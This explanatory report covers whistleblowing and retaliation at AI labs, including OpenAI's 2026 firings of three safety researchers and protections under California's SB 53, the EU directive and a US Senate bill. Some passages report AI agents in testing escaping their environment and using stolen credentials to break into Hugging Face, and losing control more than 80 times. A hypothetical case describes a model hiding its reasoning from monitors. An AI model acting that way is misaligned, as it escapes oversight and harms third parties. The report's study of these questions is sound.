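OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that he said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He also said OpenAI had told him he was fired partly because of a memo he sent the board criticising the company's protection against foreign spies. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to his dismissal. In January 2026 it fired a senior safety executive who had opposed the release of AI erotica on ChatGPT. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* reports that OpenAI accused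 her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false".

Most of these employers cited the handling of information, and none said it was punishing a warning. In some cases the stated reason may have been a pretext. But employees who think their managers won't listen tend to gather evidence or show it to someone else, so a single act can be both a warning and a breach of the rules. To tell which one a company punished, we would want to know whether it also fires people whose breaches of the same rules have nothing to do with safety, but AI companies don't publish that.

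### OpenAI's firings of October 2026

The best-documented case has the same difficulty. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped their test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Korbak and Balesni worked on the investigation. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in as an outside evaluator (an independent organisation that a lab lets examine its models, records or safety practices). Wang was a programme manager.

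All three employees had spoken freely in public. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) quotes a 10 September post in which Balesni put the chance of AI killing all humans above 10%. The next day Korbak, who lost his job less than three weeks later, wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

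The trouble seems to have started with a press article on 1 September about Astra, a new OpenAI model whose design reportedly made its reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI suspected a leak. According to the Free Press Journal's summary of *Wall Street Journal* reporting, OpenAI's security team called the three into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones and then asked to see their chats on Signal, a private messaging app. The team found disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, a safety organisation that took part in METR's investigation. The three deny leaking to the press or ever giving OpenAI's confidential information to outsiders.

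*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) and NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) report that Korbak, Balesni and Wang gave different accounts of the reasons OpenAI had given them. Korbak said the reason was how he had communicated with METR, though "talking to METR was my job", and that nobody put it in writing. Balesni said he heard that he had talked too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting work, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it.

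On 8 October they published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety leaders, urging the company to keep its models' behaviour open to monitoring and to honour its promise to let outside evaluators in. They described current employees as "afraid to speak" and said that abrupt firings like these were "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past".

OpenAI replied that each of the three had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It said in a statement quoted by ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". A research leader told staff in a memo that the company strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations and did not fire people for raising concerns.

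OpenAI has not said what information the three mishandled or who received it, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the violations were. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which any company would want to protect. The three have not shown that OpenAI's reasons were a pretext. Their use of disappearing messages doesn't help either side's case much, because it is an ordinary privacy setting but also removes the evidence that could have cleared them.

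Both sides could be sincere. According to the letter, Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it, so he was deciding what counted as sensitive. OpenAI may have judged this differently. An employee whose job is to explain the company's failures to an outside evaluator will have to make many such decisions and will be in a weak position if the rules are vague.

Many OpenAI employees have criticised the company in public and kept their jobs, which counts in its favour. OpenAI also has real reasons to worry about secrets. In a separate case in October, police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executives' meeting room, according to the Free Press Journal. But two of the three say OpenAI told them that their contact with safety organisations was the problem.

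Punishing an employee can have a chilling effect on others whether the company or the employee is right, because people learn what is safe by watching what happens to colleagues, as Edmondson described. When a company won't say which act it punished, cautious employees will avoid anything similar to what their colleague did, including conversations with evaluators that the company wants them to have. But the evidence that this has happened at OpenAI consists mostly of claims by the three people it fired.

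The dispute has since reached Congress. On 29 October, 20 House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas sent Altman a letter asking him to promise not to fire whistleblowers (workers who report wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act) for sharing safety information. They gave him until 13 November to answer 11 sets of questions, including what the three had shared and why it was grounds for firing. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a more damaging passage in the letter, based on *New York Times* reporting. Months before the Hugging Face break-in, two employees had warned executives that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

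If that account is right, fear did not stop the two employees from speaking, and their warning reached executives who could act on it, but the executives gave the schedule more weight. A colleague who heard about this might conclude that speaking up is futile, whatever she thinks about the three firings.

### Letters signed by hundreds

After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned and brought him back. He returned within five days. In Hirschman's terms, this was voice backed by a credible threat of exit, because Microsoft had offered them all jobs. The letter is weak evidence about whether dissent was safe at OpenAI. The signatories were taking the popular side, and there were too many of them to fire easily. They also had a financial motive, because a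 planned share sale that would have made many of them rich was in doubt without Altman. Helen Toner, one of the directors who had removed him, later said that some staff feared retaliation if he came back.

Staff at Google have had mixed results with letters about military work. In 2018 about 4,000 employees asked the company to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in February 2025. In May 2024 about 200 people at Google DeepMind, about 5% of its staff, signed a letter against military contracts, and *Time* reported three months later that they had received no meaningful response. Google also fired about 50 employees in spring 2024 after sit-ins against a cloud contract with Israel's government, saying they had disrupted other people's work.

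The largest letter about AI risk itself came after the Hugging Face break-in. In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the frontier", which called for slower development of the most advanced systems so that safety work could catch up. NPR credited Wang with this use of the word "pacing". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on pacing in September, and Altman promised wider access for outside evaluators. The letter may have contributed to both, but so may the widespread alarm over the break-in.

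A resignation can also encourage those who stay to speak up. In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading labs of "gaming with our lives". *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that several colleagues publicly endorsed his concerns while still working there. Researchers who had left OpenAI and Anthropic with public warnings in February were more isolated, and *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) covered their resignations as a run of individual departures. Coxon's colleagues took a smaller risk by speaking together, and Anthropic would have found it awkward to punish them for agreeing with someone already in the news.

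### Who is free to speak

Curi attributes this openness to the scarcity of top researchers. The most sought-after have received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, often with favourable vesting terms for their shares, and companies largely let them say what they like on X. Some have also influenced company policy. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that researchers had criticised, and employees say they helped to move the company towards supporting regulation. OpenAI says it bases its policy on what it sees in its technology.

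Few employees have that kind of leverage. Rival labs may compete to hire a famous scientist, but not a contractor who labels test results or an operations manager who notices a missing sign-off. An engineer on an American H-1B work visa generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change immigration status or leave the country. These workers may see problems that famous scientists miss. Curi's evidence is about an elite, and there is no good evidence that other workers are as free to speak up.

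Even elite staff are freer to share opinions than facts. OpenAI let Balesni say publicly that AI might well kill everyone, but he ran into trouble over material he had shared with outside specialists. An alarming opinion embarrasses a company somewhat, and readers can dismiss it. A regulator deciding whether to stop a release needs to know what the model did in which test, and confidentiality rules cover that kind of information.

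In late November, more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic spoke to Mills for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026). They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some wanted to stop training new ones, and several thought executives no longer grasped how severe the risks were. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

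The October firings had not silenced everyone. But Mills's sources are unnamed, even though Korbak and Balesni had discussed the same subject under their own names two months earlier. The sources may have been afraid, or they may have gone unnamed only because they were describing confidential models.

Public cases like these can prove that something happened, such as OpenAI's exit papers threatening people's equity. They can't show how often it happens, because reporters hear about resignations and firings, while silent employees leave no record and a concern that a manager quietly fixes isn't news. Suppose 200 employees at a lab have a serious concern in a given year, and ten of them end up in the newspapers after leaving. The other 190 may all have told a manager and received a good answer, or they may all have kept quiet. The news coverage would be the same in both cases, and distinguishing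 between them would require something like an anonymous survey of the whole staff.

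## Reporting channels and legal protection for AI company staff

Most American whistleblower laws protect employees who report that their company is breaking the law, but many of the practices that worry AI company staff are legal. Congress has not banned companies from training a model they can't reliably monitor, so an engineer who warns the government about one may have no federal protection if she is fired for it. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that the federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only from government employees. Private-sector protections mostly cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud. Most states protect only reports of lawbreaking, though New York goes further.

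The "Right to Warn" signatories complained about this gap in 2024. California and the European Union have since narrowed it in different ways, and Congress is considering a bill that would narrow it further.

### Using laws written for other purposes

In July 2024 *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about the company's staff agreements. They cited SEC Rule 21F-17, which forbids actions that impede people from contacting the agency about possible securities violations, including threats to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The complaint alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to waive SEC whistleblower rewards. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures.

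The SEC's whistleblower protection rule applies to private companies as well as public ones. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 because its severance agreements made departing staff give up whistleblower rewards. But the rule only protects reports about securities violations. An employee worried about a dangerous model would have to argue that the company had misled its investors about the danger.

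Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, copied tens of thousands of pages of internal documents and told the SEC in 2021 that the company had misled investors about the harm its platforms did. She also gave documents to *The Wall Street Journal* and testified before Congress.

In December 2023 Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, found that the company's AI image generator would produce violent and sexualised pictures. He reported this internally, and Microsoft referred him to OpenAI, whose model the product used. When he published an open letter about the problem, Microsoft's lawyers told him to take it down. In March 2024 he wrote to Microsoft's board and the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer regulator, complaining among other things that Microsoft marketed the app as suitable for all ages. Microsoft soon blocked some of the prompts he had tested.

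Haugen and Jones both complained about products that the public already used. With an unreleased model, it is harder to point to a customer or investor whom the company has deceived.

### What California's SB 53 protects

California's first attempt to close the gap, SB 1047, would have protected nearly everyone who worked on AI development, including contractors and advisers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed a narrower bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some duties apply only to large developers, defined as those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

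The law gives the strongest rights to "covered employees", whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a danger even if the company has broken no law, provided they have reasonable cause to believe that the danger is specific and substantial and results from a "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

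A covered employee can report a problem to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over her, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or correct it. The company may not retaliate against her or use a contract to stop her from reporting.

Employees outside this group have fewer rights, but more than they had before SB 53. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, points out that California already protected any employee who reported a violation of the law, and that SB 53 created new violations to report. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, avoid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. An engineer who doesn't work on safety could therefore tell the attorney general that her company had skipped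 a test it had committed to in its framework.

The rules for lawsuits favour the employee. She must first show that her report probably contributed to her punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate, independent reasons. In a dispute over mishandled information, it might need to show how it treated other staff who broke the same rule. The court can grant relief before trial, and must consider the chilling effect on her colleagues in deciding whether to do so. State fines for retaliation are capped at $10,000 per violation, which LawAI calls meagre, so a lawsuit is probably the bigger deterrent.

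Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share reports and responses every quarter with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. As at nuclear plants, these updates address the belief that reporting is futile as well as the fear of reporting. But the law doesn't explicitly prohibit a company from trying to identify who sent a report. A covered employee may use the channel if she reports in good faith, but a retaliation claim requires reasonable cause. Someone with a sincere but poorly supported concern could therefore lose her anonymity and have no claim under SB 53.

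### The dispute over SB 53's late amendments

Early drafts of the bill protected contractors, board members and every employee. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* traces the narrower wording to amendments of 2 to 5 September 2025, shortly before the bill passed. An analysis for the California Assembly lists the removal of contractors among the late changes. AI companies often rely on contractors to test models for dangerous behaviour, so removing them left out some of the people most likely to find a problem.

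Tracy Rosenberg of the advocacy group Oakland Privacy told the San Francisco Public Press that an employee would need "a crystal ball" to show that a risk would cause enough damage to qualify. The law can protect warnings made before harm occurs, since a catastrophic risk only has to be foreseeable, so the outlet goes too far in claiming that it doesn't. Rosenberg's complaint about the threshold is stronger, because an employee who expects a model to kill 20 people may not qualify, whereas in New York a danger to one person can be enough.

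Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower version. He said that if too many people had these protections, more might use them unfairly against companies, and that the labs had legitimate worries about trade secrets and bad publicity. Hearing from the staff best placed to judge a risk also has some value.

The worry about trade secrets seems a better reason to limit who can receive a report than who can make one. SB 53 already limits the recipients, since it protects only reports made to officials or to people inside the company, and it exempts reports that reach the state from public-records requests. A contractor who reported to the attorney general would not be revealing anything to a competitor. Gandhi's worry about misuse is stronger, because somebody has to sort the serious reports from the rest, and LawAI warns that the state agencies need more technical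 expertise to do so.

It is too early to say how much employees use the law. The attorney general's yearly summaries of their reports begin in 2027. Meanwhile, California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in, as Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) cites unfair-competition and nuisance law, not SB 53. (Unfair-competition claims in California can rest on breaches of other laws, so this doesn't rule out a role for SB 53.)

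The complaint blames an internal culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety. It also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages, but admitted that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI told Boone that it had engaged constructively with the attorney general, and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major lab has identified. If the subpoena allegation is true, an employee could help investigators by telling them which records to request.

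### Europe's broader protection for reports of breaches

The EU's whistleblower directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, extended the directive to breaches of the Act from 2 August 2026.

The directive covers many more people than SB 53, including contractors, job applicants, former staff and shareholders. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation for someone else's report. This could matter in AI, where couples sometimes work in the same industry. To be protected, a person needs reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. She can report a breach that has not happened yet but is very likely to, and conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules without openly breaking them.

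Under the EU Whistleblower Directive, an employee may report to her company or directly to an authority. The European Commission's AI Office, which oversees the most capable models, opened an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025. Unlike California's SB 53, the directive sometimes protects going public, for example when an authority has not acted within the deadline, usually three months, or when the public is in imminent danger. If the employer then punishes her, it has to prove that it had other, justified grounds for doing so. Each member state sets its own penalties.

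A concern still has to involve a breach of EU law, but ignoring a serious danger can itself be a breach, because developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include losing control of a model. The bigger limitation is that the directive works through the national laws of EU countries, while most of the leading labs' researchers work in the United States. An engineer in San Francisco can send the AI Office a report, but she would have trouble using European law to get her job back if she were fired for reporting.

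### The bill in Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025. *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from his office, gives AI companies' restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements as a reason for the bill. It would protect employees who tell their company or the government about a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one has broken a law. Employees who suffered retaliation could seek reinstatement, back pay and damages, and the company could not use their contract to force the dispute into private arbitration.

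Sayidali and colleagues prefer this test to California's because it requires no minimum number of casualties, and courts have not read its wording as requiring a catastrophe. They give the example of an employee who foresaw the Hugging Face break-in and warned a government body. Under SB 53, she would have had to argue that the risk included harm on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion, whereas the federal bill would have let her make a more modest claim. The drawback is that employees and companies may disagree about what counts as "substantial", and only a court can settle the dispute.

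The bill has support in both parties, and 22 groups backed it in a letter described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. But LegisLetter's tracking page, *S. 1792*, lists no action since the day the bill was introduced and referred to a committee. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, this time including contractors. Congress was still working on the defence bill in early December, and the protections had not become law.

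### One concern under three sets of rules

Suppose an evaluator at a large AI lab finds that a new model often hides its reasoning from the systems that monitor it. She thinks the company should stop using the model internally until the monitoring improves. As far as she knows, the company has broken no law. The table shows whether each set of rules would protect her if it applied where she works.

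| Whom she tells | SB 53 | EU directive | Federal bill (not yet law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her manager | Yes, if the risk is catastrophic | Yes, if she reasonably suspects a breach | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific |
| A regulator | Same test, for the attorney general or a federal authority | Same test | Same test |
| An outside evaluator | No | No, unless it runs the lab's reporting channel | No |
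| A reporter | No | Only in limited cases, such as imminent danger | No |

Under SB 53 she is almost certainly a covered employee, because assessing such risks is her job. She may have trouble meeting the law's threshold, though, because "We can no longer tell what the model is doing" describes a weakness in the company's defences, not a catastrophe. She would do better to explain what could follow, for example that the model could attack a hospital network during a test and nobody would notice for days.

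If the employee worked in Paris, she could argue that the company had failed to assess or reduce a systemic risk. If the company had complied with the AI Act and she thought the Act too lenient, the EU whistleblower directive would not protect her. The US federal bill would be the easiest for her to use, because she would not need to show a breach or a likely death toll.

She should also check whether the company has obeyed the law. If its published framework promises effective monitoring before it uses a model internally, using the model without such monitoring may violate SB 53. A misleading public statement about how well the monitoring works may also violate it. In either case, she or a colleague in the sales department could report a violation without showing a catastrophic risk.

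The most awkward result is that the employee has no protection if she tells an outside evaluator. An organisation like METR may be better able than a regulator to judge whether the monitoring has failed, and the lab may already have given it access to the model. But the employee needs the company's permission to share what she knows, and the October 2026 firings show how easily a company and its staff can disagree about what was permitted. She is probably safest writing to her manager or using the anonymous channel, then going to the attorney general if the monthly updates show that nothing is happening. That may be too slow if the company plans to release the model next week.

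### What the labs promise

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, a few months after the scandal over its exit agreements. The policy gives staff an anonymous hotline and recognises their right to report to government agencies. Anthropic covers the subject in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the risks of its models. In the October 2024 version, Anthropic provides a way for staff to report breaches of that policy anonymously, promises protection from retaliation, and rules out non-disparagement terms that would stop people from raising safety concerns in public. xAI's 2025 safety framework is much briefer on the subject, but mentions protection for staff who tell government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. Google has relied mainly on the general code of conduct of its parent company, Alphabet.

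Koch, one of the three writers who praised the federal bill, founded the AI Whistleblower Initiative. In 2025 the group began a campaign called "Publish Your Policies", which asked AI companies to release their full whistleblowing policies, and then evidence that the policies work. Publishing the policies lets lawyers look for loopholes and lets job applicants compare companies. It also helps current staff, because asking the legal department for a copy may reveal that an employee is thinking of using the policy.

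The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, compares AI companies in its AI Safety Index. Its staff collect public documents and send the companies a questionnaire, and a panel of outside experts then grades each company. The July 2025 edition used 33 indicators. The whistleblowing indicators covered whether a company publishes its policy, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who speak up. They counted towards a broader grade for governance and accountability rather than a separate whistleblowing grade.

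OpenAI was the only company in that edition to have published its full whistleblowing policy, yet it got a C− for governance and accountability, while Anthropic got an A−. This suggests that the panel gave limited weight to publishing a policy. It doesn't show that Anthropic's staff felt freer to speak, because the grade also reflected matters such as corporate structure. In the December 2025 edition, both companies received a C+ overall, the highest grade awarded. The panel could judge incidents that had become public, but it had no survey of what ordinary employees believed.

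### What a policy can't show

A policy records a company's promises but doesn't show how it treated the last person who spoke up. Staff may not even know how to use a reporting channel, as at the New Jersey hospital. SB 53 now requires large developers to have a channel, so having one is no longer much evidence that a lab is open to bad news.

Staff surveys would be better evidence, and many labs have accepted the idea in principle. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI, which commits them to promoting a healthy risk culture. The code's signs of such a culture include anonymous surveys showing that staff are comfortable raising concerns, and reporting channels that staff use and that lead managers to act. It doesn't require companies to publish the survey results, and none of the three appears to publish them or regular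 counts of safety concerns raised and resolved.

Large developers could publish how many concerns they received, how long they took to answer them, and how often they changed a decision as a result. This would take little extra work, since SB 53 already requires them to share reports and responses with their directors every quarter. Because a low count could mean either that staff had few concerns or that they were afraid to report them, developers would also need to publish survey results, including answers about executives as well as teammates.
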